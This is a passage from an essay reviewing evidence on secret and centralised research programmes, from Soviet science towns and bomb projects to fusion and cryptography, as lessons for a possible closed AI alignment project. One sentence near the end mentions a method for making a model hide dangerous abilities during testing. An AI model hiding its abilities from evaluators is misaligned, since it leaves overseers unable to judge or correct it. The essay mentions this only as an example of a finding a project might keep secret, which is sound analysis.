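| Residents with a degree, 2010 | 4 to 5 percentage points more | yes |
| Residents with a postgraduate qualification, 2010 | 0.2 points more | yes |
| European patent applications, 2006–2015 | 9 to 10 more per town | yes |
| Light at night, seen by satellite | brighter by about half a standard deviation | yes |
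| Share of jobs in research and computing | about 2 points more | no |
| Monthly pay, high-skilled work | about $250 more | no |
| Monthly pay, low-skilled work | $100 to $120 more | no |
| Output per worker in small firms | higher, but not clearly so in manufacturing | no |

About 22.5% of people in science towns had degrees, against 11% elsewhere, but matching each town with a similar place removes more than half of that gap. Each science town produced nine or ten extra patent applications over ten years, which is only about one a year.

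These advantages have lasted surprisingly well. Between 1990 and 1992, Russian spending on research fell from about 2% of national income to 0.74%, and half of the country's researchers lost their jobs over the transition. Yet the towns' lead in night-time light did not shrink between 1992 and 2010. Residents born after 1965 are better educated than their counterparts elsewhere, so ageing Soviet scientists don't fully explain the effect.

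Current government money does not explain most of the science towns' advantage. They spend about as much per resident as the towns they are matched with and receive smaller transfers from the state. Since the early 2000s the government has again supported 14 of the science towns, and when Schweiger and colleagues exclude those 14, most of the differences remain. The patent advantage falls by about half, though, either because the new money pays for inventions or because officials chose to support the most inventive towns.

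The economists' explanation is that people tend to stay where they or their parents already live, and that skilled people are more productive near other skilled people, which raises their pay and gives them another reason to stay. A hidden advantage could in theory explain the results instead, but to overturn the finding about degrees, it would have to multiply a place's odds of becoming a science town by about 3.5, which seems unlikely given how officials chose the sites.

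The Soviet state could assign people to a town. CEPR's column tentatively suggests that a government in a market economy would have to pay skilled people a subsidy of about 150% of the local wage to draw a similar concentration of them to an ordinary town.

### What the comparison leaves out

These are measures of prosperity decades after the programme ended. They do not show whether Soviet research went faster because the government had concentrated it or closed it off. A town that received thousands of scientists, new institutes and good housing would probably be better educated 60 years later even if its laboratory had achieved nothing. Testing whether concentration helped research would require comparing the same scientists, with the same budget, working together and spread over ordinary universities. The matched towns used for comparison here received no such scientists.

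Schweiger and colleagues acknowledge that their calculations cannot show whether the science towns made the country better off overall. If officials moved a physicist from Leningrad to Sarov, Sarov would gain at Leningrad's expense.

It provides even less evidence about the effects of closure. The economists matched closed science towns with other closed places, typically ones with military bases. This sensibly kept them from mistaking the effects of closure for those of the research, but it also removed the effects of closure from the comparison. In the 2018 version, the five science towns without a match were all closed. Russia's statistical office publishes almost nothing on closed cities for security reasons, so the findings on pay and small firms come only from open towns.

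The economists compare towns that worked on secret subjects, mainly aviation, rockets and nuclear science, with the rest, and find no clear difference. But this comparison groups towns by what they researched rather than by whether they were closed, and many rocket engineers worked in towns that anyone could enter.

*The Fates of Soviet Secret Cities* (Chang and Becker, 2022) is the closest thing to a separate analysis of closed cities. It uses satellite images of night-time light to compare them with ordinary cities after the Soviet collapse. Some of the Russian cities that stayed closed have thrived, which Chang and Becker attribute mainly to their skilled people and government support. Ukrainian ones were more likely to decline, because they had no such support and had lost their links with Russia's arms industry. Both groups had been closed under the same Soviet system, so their fates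 depended heavily on what came afterwards. Again, night-time light is evidence about the local economy, not about research.

### What the invention records can and cannot tell

A 2024 review of Russian economic history concluded that nobody had systematically measured the results of Soviet research and that scholars had only case studies to go on, especially for the decades after the Second World War. *Constructing the Soviet Patent Dataset* (Fadeev, Lerner and Moscona, 2025), a paper for a US National Bureau of Economic Research conference, cites this review and tries to fill the gap.

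Fadeev and colleagues gathered more than 2.8 million Soviet and Russian records from 1924 to 2025. Most of the Soviet ones are inventor's certificates, which gave inventors recognition and a payment based on how the invention was used, but left ownership with the state. Soviet officials also recorded which inventions factories adopted and how much money each one saved. Fadeev and colleagues know of no other patent system that did this. Once they have fully digitised the records of adoption and savings, researchers will be able to measure how useful inventions were more directly than by counting patents.

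The results so far are descriptive. The Soviet Union registered fewer inventions a year than the United States but narrowed the gap considerably between the early 1960s and the 1980s. After adjusting for field and year, Soviet certificates listed about 1.6 more inventors on average than American patents, and American inventors averaged about 0.7 more inventions each. Among people with at least three inventions, the Americans stayed active about two years longer. Soviet teams may have been less productive per person, or colleagues and bosses may have shared credit more freely because a certificate brought a payment but no exclusive rights. I don't think the data can distinguish between these explanations yet.

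The dataset has no breakdown by town. For much of the period the certificates named inventors but not their employers, and the researchers still have to link people to organisations.

Secrecy also hides much of the most relevant evidence. Fadeev and colleagues count 491,617 certificates that remain classified, while the United States had only 6,471 secrecy orders on inventions in force in late 2024. From 1959, the official Soviet bulletin listed certificates in order of technical class and printed the numbers of many secret ones without descriptions. Fadeev and colleagues can therefore often infer a secret invention's field from the entries on either side, but not whether the invention was any good.

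The broad history gives reason not to credit or blame the towns too quickly. In the late 1950s, many people thought the Soviet Union had nearly caught up with the United States in technology or even passed it. By the 1980s, it was plainly far behind in computers and automated machine tools, and its own productivity statistics suggested the same. Closed cities existed in both periods, so they can't by themselves explain both the rise and the decline.

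### The case for the towns, and the case against

Defenders of the Soviet model can point out that a poor country that had lost more than 20 million people in the war tested an atomic bomb within four years, reached rough nuclear parity with the United States, and put the first satellite and the first person into orbit. It did this by giving a few fields the best people and equipment for decades, whatever happened to the rest of the economy. The towns also created communities of experts, many of which survived a financial collapse that would have scattered most research groups. They are better evidence than Los Alamos that a government today could build a permanent body of alignment specialists, rather than just a three-year crash programme.

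I find this persuasive about commitment and concentration, but much less so about isolation. Around two-thirds of Soviet research spending went on military purposes, so the closed laboratories got priority for nearly everything, and we would expect them to do well whether or not they were isolated. They also succeeded mostly where the state could specify what it wanted and check whether it had got it, as with a bomb. Civilian industry, which needed a steady flow of new ideas from many places, did badly. Secrecy probably made this worse by keeping hundreds of thousands of inventions from engineers who might have used them. It also let officials hide accidents from the people living nearby.

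Some of the best work also came from towns without fences. Akademgorodok is one example, but the rocket programme is a closer comparison with Arzamas-16 because it had similar political backing, urgency and military secrecy. Korolev's bureau, which designed the rockets for the first satellite and the first human spaceflight, worked in an ordinary industrial town just outside Moscow. The town, now called Korolev, is not among the 23 that Schweiger and colleagues list as closed.

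## Which well-funded central or secret programmes failed, and why?

Los Alamos and the Soviet bomb laboratory are famous because they worked. Other programmes were well funded and centrally led but still fell well short of their goals. Some of these were open, so secrecy can't explain why they fell short.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason. The machines were meant to store facts and rules, draw conclusions from them on many processors at once, and infer what a user wanted. A central institute ran the research with engineers from the large computer companies. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

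The planners built the whole project on logic programming, and the institute designed both its software and its hardware around it. In logic programming, the programmer states what is true, for example that a parent of a parent is a grandparent, and the machine searches for answers that follow. The programmer doesn't write out the steps of the calculation.

Japan's Fifth Generation project produced working parallel machines and a lot of software, but Japan's computer companies did not want them. By June 1992 the government was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reprints a New York Times report from that month, which attributes the failure to the speed of change in the industry. Logic machines had seemed a wise choice in 1982, but by 1992 the industry had gone in another direction. Japan's ability to stick with a long-term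 plan, which had alarmed American companies when the project began, had become a weakness. The newspaper saw a similar danger in Japan's high-definition television system, an analogue design that had taken two decades to develop and was reaching the market just as some engineers expected a switch to digital.

Some dispute that the project failed. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that it was meant as basic research for the international community, never as a way to make Japanese industry more competitive. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, calls it an outstanding success, though he says he had shared its director's vision of logic since 1979. The project certainly did some good by training hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers in advanced computer science, but this meets only the lowest standard for a result.

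Others think the foundation itself was weak. *Middle History of Logic Programming* (Hewitt, 2009) disputes the claim that all computation amounts to logical deduction, especially when many processes run at once. Hewitt had developed a competing approach, so he wasn't a neutral judge either.

Treleaven (1992) defends the planners in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, arguing that they had no alternative to logic in 1982 because neural networks (the technique behind today's AI) were "a good seven years away". He is probably right that nobody could have justified a national programme based on neural networks that year, which excuses the choice of logic but not the lack of a backup. The physicist John Hopfield published an influential paper on neural networks in 1982, for which he later shared a Nobel Prize, and other researchers popularised the main training method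 in 1986. The ministry could have paid for a small group in 1982 and expanded it later, much as Los Alamos kept a small group working on implosion.

Treleaven describes how the project's planners brought together Japan's leading experts, collected information from the best people worldwide and built a consensus. So their choice of logic was a reasonable bet rather than a result of ignorance or political pressure, but the plan then left them little room to change it.

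### The Human Brain Project

In 2013 the European Commission chose the neuroscientist Henry Markram to lead the Human Brain Project, whose central aim was to simulate a human brain on a computer. The simulation would need tens of billions of neurons and tens of trillions of connections between them. Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014) reports an estimated budget of €1.19 billion over ten years and 113 partner organisations.

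The project started in October 2013 and was in serious trouble within a year. Its three-person executive committee decided to cut cognitive and systems neuroscience, the fields that study how the brain produces thought and behaviour. On 7 July 2014, 154 European neuroscientists sent the Commission an open letter. Grant's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott Brain Project* reports that they wrote that the project was "not on course", asked for transparency and accountability from its governing body, and threatened not to apply for its funding. The letter eventually had more than 800 signatures.

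The Commission at first defended the project's right to set its own scientific scope, but agreed to examine its management. A mediation committee of 27 scientists then reviewed the dispute, and all but two of them agreed with the critics on almost every point, Scientific American reported. The committee also objected to Markram chairing the bodies that ran the project while sitting on the boards that were supposed to advise it. *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (Physics Today, 2015) reports that the project's board voted on 26 February 2015 to disband the executive committee, and that the mediators recommended restoring the fields that had been cut.

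In September 2015, after the leadership had changed, researchers were still waiting for the new board's revised goals. The project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It produced detailed brain atlases, computers that imitate some features of neurons, and an online platform for sharing data and models, but it did not produce a simulation of a whole human brain.

In *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong and How to Fix It*, Theil (2015) asks whether the project failed because of poor management or because of something wrong with big science in general. Another possible cause is the goal of simulating the human brain. In 2013 the only animal whose complete nervous system biologists had mapped was a worm with 302 neurons, and they could not yet fully explain its behaviour from the map. Better managers could not have supplied the missing data. The project still had not built the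 simulation after eight years under its new governance, which suggests that the original aim was out of reach.

Management also mattered, because a more representative leadership might have dropped the aim earlier or never adopted it. The American BRAIN Initiative, which also began in 2013, gave grants to many separate laboratories, largely to develop tools for observing the brain. It has avoided a comparable revolt and helped pay for the first complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain. But its goals were easier to reach, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from spreading the money across laboratories.

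### Why nuclear projects became slower

The best evidence on secret programmes comes from countries that tried to build nuclear weapons, because researchers have a nearly complete list of these attempts, including the failures. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans examines 17 cases in which a country's leaders clearly decided to pursue a bomb. He counts a project as successful when it carries out its first working test or, in rare cases, produces usable weapons without one.

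| Start of project | Projects | Successes | Average time to success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1940s to 1960s | 7 | 7 | about 7 years |
| 1970 onwards | 10 | 3 | about 17 years |

Countries had abandoned six of the seven later projects that had not succeeded, and the seventh, Iran's, was unresolved when Hymans wrote. The drop in the success rate is unlikely to be luck, because if the ten successes had fallen at random among the 17 projects, the chance that they would include all seven early ones is about 1 in 160. The average times are less reliable, since the later average combines just three cases, which took 5 years (South Africa), 18 (Pakistan) and 29 (North Korea). Hymans leaves out countries that, in his view, only explored the idea, including wartime Germany. Counting Germany as a failure would make the early record seven out of eight, which hardly changes the pattern.

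If technical difficulty were the main obstacle, we would expect the opposite, because later projects could draw on published science and most of the countries had already run a research reactor.

Hymans blames political interference. He argues that scientists and engineers do this work well when they have enough resources, control their own work and feel committed to the goal. Leaders are more likely to allow this in states where rules limit their power over officials. Where power depends on personal loyalty to a ruler, leaders tend to overrule experts and promote flatterers. Most early projects took place in the first kind of state and most later ones in the second. A review for the Carnegie Endowment (2013) concludes from the book's cases that projects do best with high priority, gifted managers and leaders who do not interfere.

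China seems to contradict this, because it was poor, isolated and under Mao Zedong's personal rule, yet it tested a nuclear bomb after nine years. In a later essay, *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans credits General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and put expertise ahead of political reliability. Nie liked to say, "As a manager, I am a servant." The test came three years ahead of schedule and two years before Mao's Cultural Revolution, which badly disrupted China's nuclear submarine project. Hymans thinks a merely competent manager would not have finished before the Cultural Revolution began.

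Iraq spent roughly a billion dollars over nearly a decade without producing any bomb material. Libya bought a complete set of equipment for making bomb material, but much of it was still in its packing crates when inspectors came to remove it years later.

Argentina's fusion project was more literally isolated, although it was aimed at energy and Hymans does not count it among the 17. After the Second World War, President Juan Perón gave the Austrian physicist Ronald Richter a laboratory on a secluded island in the Andes to achieve controlled nuclear fusion. In 1951 Perón announced to the world that Richter had succeeded, but Richter had misread his own experiment. Richter had no peer-reviewed publications, and Perón's support for him had alienated Argentina's own physicists, who could have checked the work. A commission inspected the laboratory in 1952 and found no evidence of fusion, and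 the government closed it.

Isolation helped a basic error go uncorrected until after the president had announced the result as a triumph. It did not cause the project's failure, because nobody could have achieved controlled fusion on that island in the 1950s.

### Poverty, treaties and weak industry

Poverty might instead explain the failures, since most of the later projects were in developing countries. Hymans replies that the countries that failed started with a higher average income per person than those that succeeded. This is a good answer to the claim that they could not afford a bomb, but income per person is a poor measure of industrial strength. An oil exporter can be fairly rich and still lack experienced engineers and precision factories. China and India were much poorer but had far larger populations to draw scientists from.

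The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is another possible explanation for the decline. Hymans points out that its inspections and export controls were weak until the early 1990s, and that inspectors and Western intelligence missed most of Iraq's project before the 1991 Gulf War. The decline had begun long before then. But even weak controls could have delayed a country that needed foreign parts, so the treaty may explain more of the decline than he allows.

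Outsiders also directly ended three of the six abandoned projects. South Korea gave up under American pressure, war interrupted Iraq's project, and Israel bombed Syria's suspected reactor. Hymans argues that Iraq was nowhere near success when the war came, but we can infer little about how well the other two projects were run from the fact that they ended.

Several of these objections come up in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), a set of reviews of the book with a reply from Hymans. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, notes that Stalin's Soviet Union ran the second-fastest project. Its leaders respected the scientists' independence in this one field, which supports Hymans's claim about management but not his claim that the type of state explains it. Fuhrmann also thinks the case studies show that management matters, but not how much it matters compared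 with other causes.

Another reviewer, Gaurav Kampani, challenges Hymans's account of Iraq. Saddam Hussein mostly left his scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, and they still achieved little. Kampani blames the project's scientific head, Jafar Dhia Jafar, who compartmentalised information, restricted contact between colleagues and insisted on his own technical approach over one that had already worked elsewhere. Kampani adds that Iraq was short of skilled staff and had weak industry. Hymans answers that Saddam was always a threat in the background, and that the worst interference began in 1987, when Saddam's son-in-law took over.

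Kampani's account of the early years is convincing. It implies that keeping politicians out of a closed alignment project would not be enough if the scientist in charge could impose the same restrictions on everyone else.

### Skills that people cannot pass on in writing

Biological weapons programmes provide evidence about secrecy itself. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) compares the American and Soviet state programmes with the smaller programmes of Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She interviewed people who had worked in the two large programmes. All five programmes achieved less than their sponsors wanted, although the American and Soviet ones produced weapons that worked by her definition.

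Her explanation centres on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people have but don't write down. Researchers could put some of it into words, but they usually notice what a colleague is missing only when working together. Other skills are too complex or too unconscious to describe, and people acquire them through long collaboration. Written procedures are therefore never complete, and a team that receives the documents without the people may fail to repeat the work. Both large programmes suffered long delays and repeated failures when they moved work between sites.

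Secrecy makes this kind of learning harder. To avoid detection, managers scatter teams, limit contact between them and choose staff for loyalty over skill. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) discusses the results. The programme's sites were far apart, innovative laboratories could not share their advances with the others, and frightened staff often falsified results. Despite enormous spending, the programme failed to reach its main new goals in its last two decades.

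The effect of secrecy in that period is hard to isolate because the new goals were harder than the old ones, the Soviet economy was in poor shape, and the security police and the Communist Party had representatives in every facility. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley agrees that the causes worked together and does not estimate how much each contributed.

The American programme is a useful check on her argument. It had a rich country and strong industry behind it, and for most of its life it had no ban to hide from, yet it still disappointed its sponsors. It had low priority, several military and scientific bodies competed over it, and officials kept reorganising it. It also had no one like Groves of the Manhattan Project to win steady government support. A programme can therefore fail even when it doesn't have to hide from inspectors, and weak central direction can also do serious damage.

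Hymans, who also reviewed this book, suggests that fragmentation may have helped Soviet scientists, because a large and confusing programme gave them places to hide from Moscow. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that they were far from independent, and that what progress they made came from a few directors and politicians who worked around the system. Her reply better explains why good work did not spread, but neither has a measure of independence that would settle the question.

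She also uses South Africa to challenge Hymans's emphasis on leaving scientists alone. The programme's director, Wouter Basson, had complete freedom from political and military control, and she says he used it to enrich himself. Hymans counters that the programme did its main assigned job of supplying weapons for assassinations. If he is right, the programme was corrupt but not a technical failure.

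### Which causes recur

The most common problem was that someone in charge could persist with a bad decision because no qualified person had the power to overrule them. This happened in the Human Brain Project before 2015, in Iraq, in the Soviet bioweapons programme and on Richter's island. Basson, who worked without oversight, is a related case. The person in charge was sometimes a politician and sometimes a scientist, so giving scientists full control does not remove the problem.

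The Fifth Generation project and the American bioweapons programme do not fit this pattern. The Japanese planners consulted widely but had no fallback when the field moved on. The Americans reorganised their programme so often that the work kept stopping and starting. A central project needs enough stability for people to build up skill, and a way to drop a method that isn't working.

Neither lack of money nor a poor national economy was the main cause in any of the larger cases, since Japan, the European Union and the United States all had failures. Weak industry probably did hold back Iraq and Libya. An unreachable goal explains much of why the Human Brain Project and Richter failed, but it can't explain the failed bomb projects, because other countries had already built bombs. An alignment project would be more like the Japanese and European cases, since nobody has shown that its goal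 is achievable.

Secrecy doesn't separate the failures from the successes either. Two open programmes missed their main goals, while China and the Soviet Union built atomic bombs in secret. Openness did speed up the correction of the Human Brain Project, because critics could see what its leaders were doing. The executive committee was gone less than eight months after the critics' letter.

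## What happens to research when it is cut off or kept secret?

The programmes described so far differed in funding, politics and goals as well as secrecy, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of secrecy. A few studies come closer by comparing similar researchers who differed mainly in how much they could read or share.

Isolation can harm research by keeping outside ideas from insiders and by keeping insiders' ideas from everyone else. Two-way isolation does both. A closed alignment project would presumably have one-way isolation, in which its staff release nothing but still read whatever others publish, since nobody has a reason to stop them from reading.

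### Science divides in 1914

The best measurement of what researchers lose when they can't follow foreign work comes from the First World War. The war cut Allied scientists off from those in Germany, Austria-Hungary and the other Central Powers, and they then boycotted their former enemies until 1926. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) uses the arrival stamps on journals in Harvard's library to measure the delays. A German chemistry journal that took about 26 days to arrive before the war took about 500 days in 1917 and still took about 100 in the early 1920s.

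After 1914, the share of citations going to recent research from the other camp fell by about 85%, relative to research from home. This was probably because scientists hadn't seen the new work. If they had been refusing to credit the enemy, they should have stopped citing the enemy's older papers too, but citations to foreign work from before the war did not fall disproportionately.

To measure the effect on output, the economists compared scientists who had relied on top foreign research with scientists who had relied on top research from home. Their worked example is American biochemistry and biology. Before the war, 32% of the American biochemists' citations to leading papers went to what became the enemy camp, mostly Germany, against 6% for the biologists. Both groups lived through the war in the same country, so the economists could subtract one change from the other:

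effect of lost access = (change in biochemists' output) − (change in biologists' output)

Comparing biochemists with biologists cancels out any disruption that hit both groups equally. Iaria and colleagues estimated the relationship across 8,734 university scientists in many fields and countries. Applied to these two fields, their estimate implies that biochemists published about 30% fewer papers a year than if they had fared like the biologists.

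The war could still have hurt the internationally oriented fields in some other way. The result holds when the economists account for deaths and fighting in each country, and when they leave out chemists, many of whom worked on weapons. It becomes less certain when they allow for separate yearly changes in each camp, but it is strong again in their most demanding version, which allows for separate yearly changes in every field within each camp.

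Losing access to the top 1% of papers did about twice as much damage as losing access to the top 3% or 5%. Scientists with above-median records also lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the rest. That comparison is in absolute terms, and someone who writes ten times as many papers loses ten times as many from the same percentage cut, so it doesn't show that isolation is especially bad for the ablest people. Still, a project that gathers the most productive researchers has the most output to lose.

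The two camps' research also became less similar, judging by the titles of their papers. The scientists who lost access produced fewer papers that led to Nobel nominations and introduced fewer new scientific terms. Two separated communities might try more ideas than one, but any such benefit did not show up in these scientists' work.

An alignment project with an internet connection would not wait 500 days for a journal, so it would avoid most of this harm. However, the scientists who had depended on the other camp had not recovered their relative output by 1930, even though German journals were reaching Harvard almost as quickly as before by 1927. They may have missed years of conversations and training that a library could not replace, though the study doesn't test this explanation.

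### Eleven thousand secret inventions

The loss to outsiders is harder to study, because secret work usually leaves no public record. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) examines an exception, the secrecy orders that the American patent office issued during the Second World War. From July 1940 the office could order an inventor to keep an application secret. An inventor who disobeyed could lose the patent and, from 1941, go to prison for up to two years. The office issued more than 11,000 of these orders during the war, covering roughly one application in 25, and lifted nearly all of them at once on 30 November 1945. Gross identified about three-quarters of the secret applications in government archives.

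Comparing the secret patents with ordinary ones would be misleading, because officials chose important inventions to keep secret. The secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same type and year. Gross therefore made two other comparisons. One used 13,131 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left alone. The other used the mass release of 1945, which made the length of secrecy depend on when a patent was filed. Secrecy delayed patents filed in 1940 and 1941 by about two and a half years on average, and hardly delayed those filed in 1945.

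Among firms outside the government's wartime research programme, inventions kept secret longer had fewer successors, as we would expect if secrecy suppresses follow-on research. After adjusting for technical field and year, these firms' secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those from 1940, which stayed secret longer. Patents that officials had considered but not made secret showed no such pattern. The loss of follow-on inventions was concentrated among those filed three or four years later and then faded, so secrecy seems to have prevented a generation of follow-on work without permanently suppressing the ideas.

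The effect does not appear in the sample as a whole, or among firms that did research for the government. The contractors may not show it because they could ask permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers. This suggests that secrecy does less harm when the people most likely to use an idea have access to it, which is encouraging for a closed project. But Gross did not measure how much the contractors shared, and they may have differed from other firms in other ways.

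When a large share of a firm's patent applications in a field were made secret, the firm was also less likely to patent in that field again. The effect lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest among small firms and those without government contracts. Gross cannot tell whether these firms stopped inventing or only stopped applying for patents. A government that plans to classify private companies' alignment work should worry that some of them might leave the field or stop telling it what they find.

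The orders do seem to have kept the ideas out of public view. Gross listed 1,143 new word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war, and tracked them in other patents and in Google's collection of scanned books. Before 1945, words from secret patents were no more common than words from patents that weren't secret. They became much more common in 1945 and stayed that way. Gross gives "radar" and "penicillin" as examples. Other wartime controls ended at about the same time, so the patent orders may not fully explain the change. The results also don't show whether foreign spies learned of the ideas.

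Even work that a closed country publishes can go unread. *Immigration & Ideas* (Ganguli, 2012) tracks American citations to papers that Russian scientists published between 1980 and 1990, when few American researchers could read Russian or meet the authors. After some of these scientists moved to the United States, Americans cited their old papers more than similar papers by colleagues who had stayed. The increase was small and lasted only a few years, partly because the papers were already old. This finding suggests that releasing a secret project's documents when it ends would not fully make up for years without contact.

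### Sharing unfinished work

A project's managers also have to decide how much its researchers should tell one another, and when. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, tested this with 733 programmers and scientists on TopCoder, a website that runs programming contests. They asked participants to write programs to compare and label genetic sequences. A computer scored each program for accuracy and speed.

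The researchers randomly assigned the participants to three groups. In the first, people worked alone for two weeks and could see only each other's scores. In the second, members could read and reuse each other's programs as soon as they were submitted. In the third, people worked alone for a week and then shared everything. The prize money was the same for each group, but in the second group half of it went to people whose earlier work the winners said they had used.

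| | No sharing | Sharing after a week | Immediate sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different technical approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Immediate sharing produced the best program by a wide margin and took less work. People found the promising approaches early and improved on them together. But under non-disclosure, more of the people assigned took part (19%, against 14%), and they reported working longer (14 hours on average, against 10). They also explored more approaches. Researchers who don't yet know which approach is right might value that variety more than a quick improvement on the current favourite.

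Boudreau and Lakhani ran each arrangement only once, and they warn against concluding that sharing generally gives better results. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, points out that the groups also differed in how much the top programs could earn and in whether participants could get credit for helping others. So sharing may not account for all of the difference in results.

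The automatic score probably helped the sharing group a great deal, because everyone could see whose program to copy. Alignment researchers have no comparable score for whether a method will work on systems more capable than people, so they could converge just as quickly on a method that only looks good. The experiment gives some support to letting several teams work separately for a while and then pool their results, but none to keeping them apart permanently.

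### Public-key cryptography, discovered twice

In traditional cryptography, two people need to share a secret key before they can exchange coded messages. Public-key cryptography, which now protects much of the internet's traffic, removes this requirement. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a second key private to unlock it.

Around 1970, James Ellis of the British intelligence agency GCHQ showed that public-key encryption was possible in principle, drawing on an American wartime report about scrambling telephone calls. He could not find a practical method, but in 1973 Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician new to the agency, found one almost as soon as he heard about the problem. His method relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from the product is extremely hard. Malcolm Williamson, a colleague,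 soon found another method.

GCHQ kept all this secret until 1997. Meanwhile, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, along with a method equivalent to Williamson's. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a method closely related to Cocks's in 1977.

This is good evidence that a secret organisation can do original and important research. GCHQ was about four years ahead of the public, but it made little practical use of its lead, partly because the calculations were slow on the computers of the day. Outsiders soon went further. Diffie and Hellman also proposed digital signatures, which let anyone check who sent a message, a use GCHQ had not developed. Researchers who published their work also attacked each other's schemes. One early scheme, based on a puzzle about packing a knapsack, looked promising in 1978 but was broken by 1982.

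GCHQ kept its own work secret throughout but could read public research, so after 1976 it got much of the follow-on work without having to do it. The public got the discovery a few years late. Both GCHQ and the public lost little because capable people outside GCHQ made the same discovery independently. If GCHQ had employed nearly everyone able to make it, the delay could have been much longer.

### The withheld cryptography findings of 2026

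A similar question arose in 2026 about ways to break codes. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government, and they restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

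The companies consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when, but they defended the research itself, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cited *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), published the day before. Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because other countries and laboratories could make the same discoveries.

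The companies' position is consistent, since doing research and publishing it are separate decisions. The case for temporary secrecy is strong here because criminals could use a published attack before banks and hospitals had changed their systems. The restriction is meant to prevent follow-on work, and it will no longer be needed once most systems have moved to the new standards.

Anthropic treated another result differently, publishing papers on it. *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) describes this result, which the company had publicly announced shortly before, as an algorithm that could in theory solve some of the mathematical puzzles intended for the next generation of codes. Publishing gives cryptographers a chance to find flaws in a system before the whole world depends on it.

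Nobody knows how long the withheld findings will stay secret. In 1974 IBM researchers discovered a powerful way to attack a common type of code, and kept quiet about it after talking to the National Security Agency, America's codebreaking agency. Academics did not publish the technique until around 1990. Such a long delay seems unlikely now that two companies have found weaknesses separately within months, although they have not said whether they found the same ones. The announcement also gives others a reason to look, and Cocks had a similar advantage because he knew that a solution should exist.

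Some alignment findings, such as a reliable way to make a model hide dangerous abilities during a test, resemble these attacks. A project could reasonably keep such findings secret until developers had fixed the problem. A method that makes models safer is more like public-key cryptography itself, because most of its value comes from other people using it.

### Fusion research before and after 1958

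Fusion research is an example of several secret projects working on a problem that none of them could solve. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all had secret programmes by the early 1950s. They hoped to produce energy by heating gas until its nuclei fused, and they worried that a working reactor could also make material for bombs. News of Ronald Richter's false claim of success in Argentina contributed to the American programme by leading the Princeton astronomer Lyman Spitzer to think about how to hold hot gas in a magnetic field. He soon proposed a machine to do it.

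The secrecy began to break down in 1956, when Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb programme, lectured on fusion at Harwell, a British nuclear laboratory. Britain and the United States declassified most of their work in time for a conference in Geneva in September 1958. Physicists there discovered that they had been duplicating one another's work. Americans and Russians had independently invented the same kind of magnetic trap, and all three countries had struggled with the same instabilities, which made the hot gas escape.

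The greatest benefit of openness came ten years later. In 1968 Soviet physicists reported heating gas to around ten million degrees in a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine they had been developing since the 1950s. Many Western physicists doubted the measurements. The Soviet laboratory invited a British team to bring its own laser equipment to Moscow, and in 1969 the team confirmed the result. American laboratories quickly switched to tokamaks, which became the leading design worldwide.

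Openness did not make fusion easy, however. Decades later, no country had a fusion power station. Physicists could also still ignore a good warning. Kurchatov had explained in 1956 that neutrons from some machines look like a sign of fusion but have another cause. In January 1958 Harwell's leaders nevertheless announced that neutrons from their machine probably came from fusion. They withdrew the claim a few months later.

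A different branch of fusion research, which uses lasers to crush pellets of fuel, stayed partly secret in the United States until the 1990s because it was close to hydrogen bomb design. In 2022 an American laboratory used this approach to get more energy out of a pellet than the lasers had put in. Secrecy had not ruined the field, though the laboratory built the machine after most of the restrictions had ended.

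We can't know how fast fusion research would have advanced if it had been open from the start, because theory and instruments also improved after 1958. But fusion programs did duplicate each other's work before 1958, and rival governments would probably do the same if each set up a secret alignment project.

### Reading everything and publishing nothing

One-way isolation would spare an alignment project most of the harm that Iaria and colleagues measured. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, adopted a similar policy in 2018, when it stopped publishing most of its new alignment research. The arrangement has three weaknesses.

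Much of what researchers learn from outsiders isn't in print, as Niels Bohr's visits to Los Alamos showed, and today's AI companies leave a great deal unpublished. People also tend to share more with colleagues who can share something in return, and a researcher who can't describe her problem is unlikely to hear that someone recently solved it.

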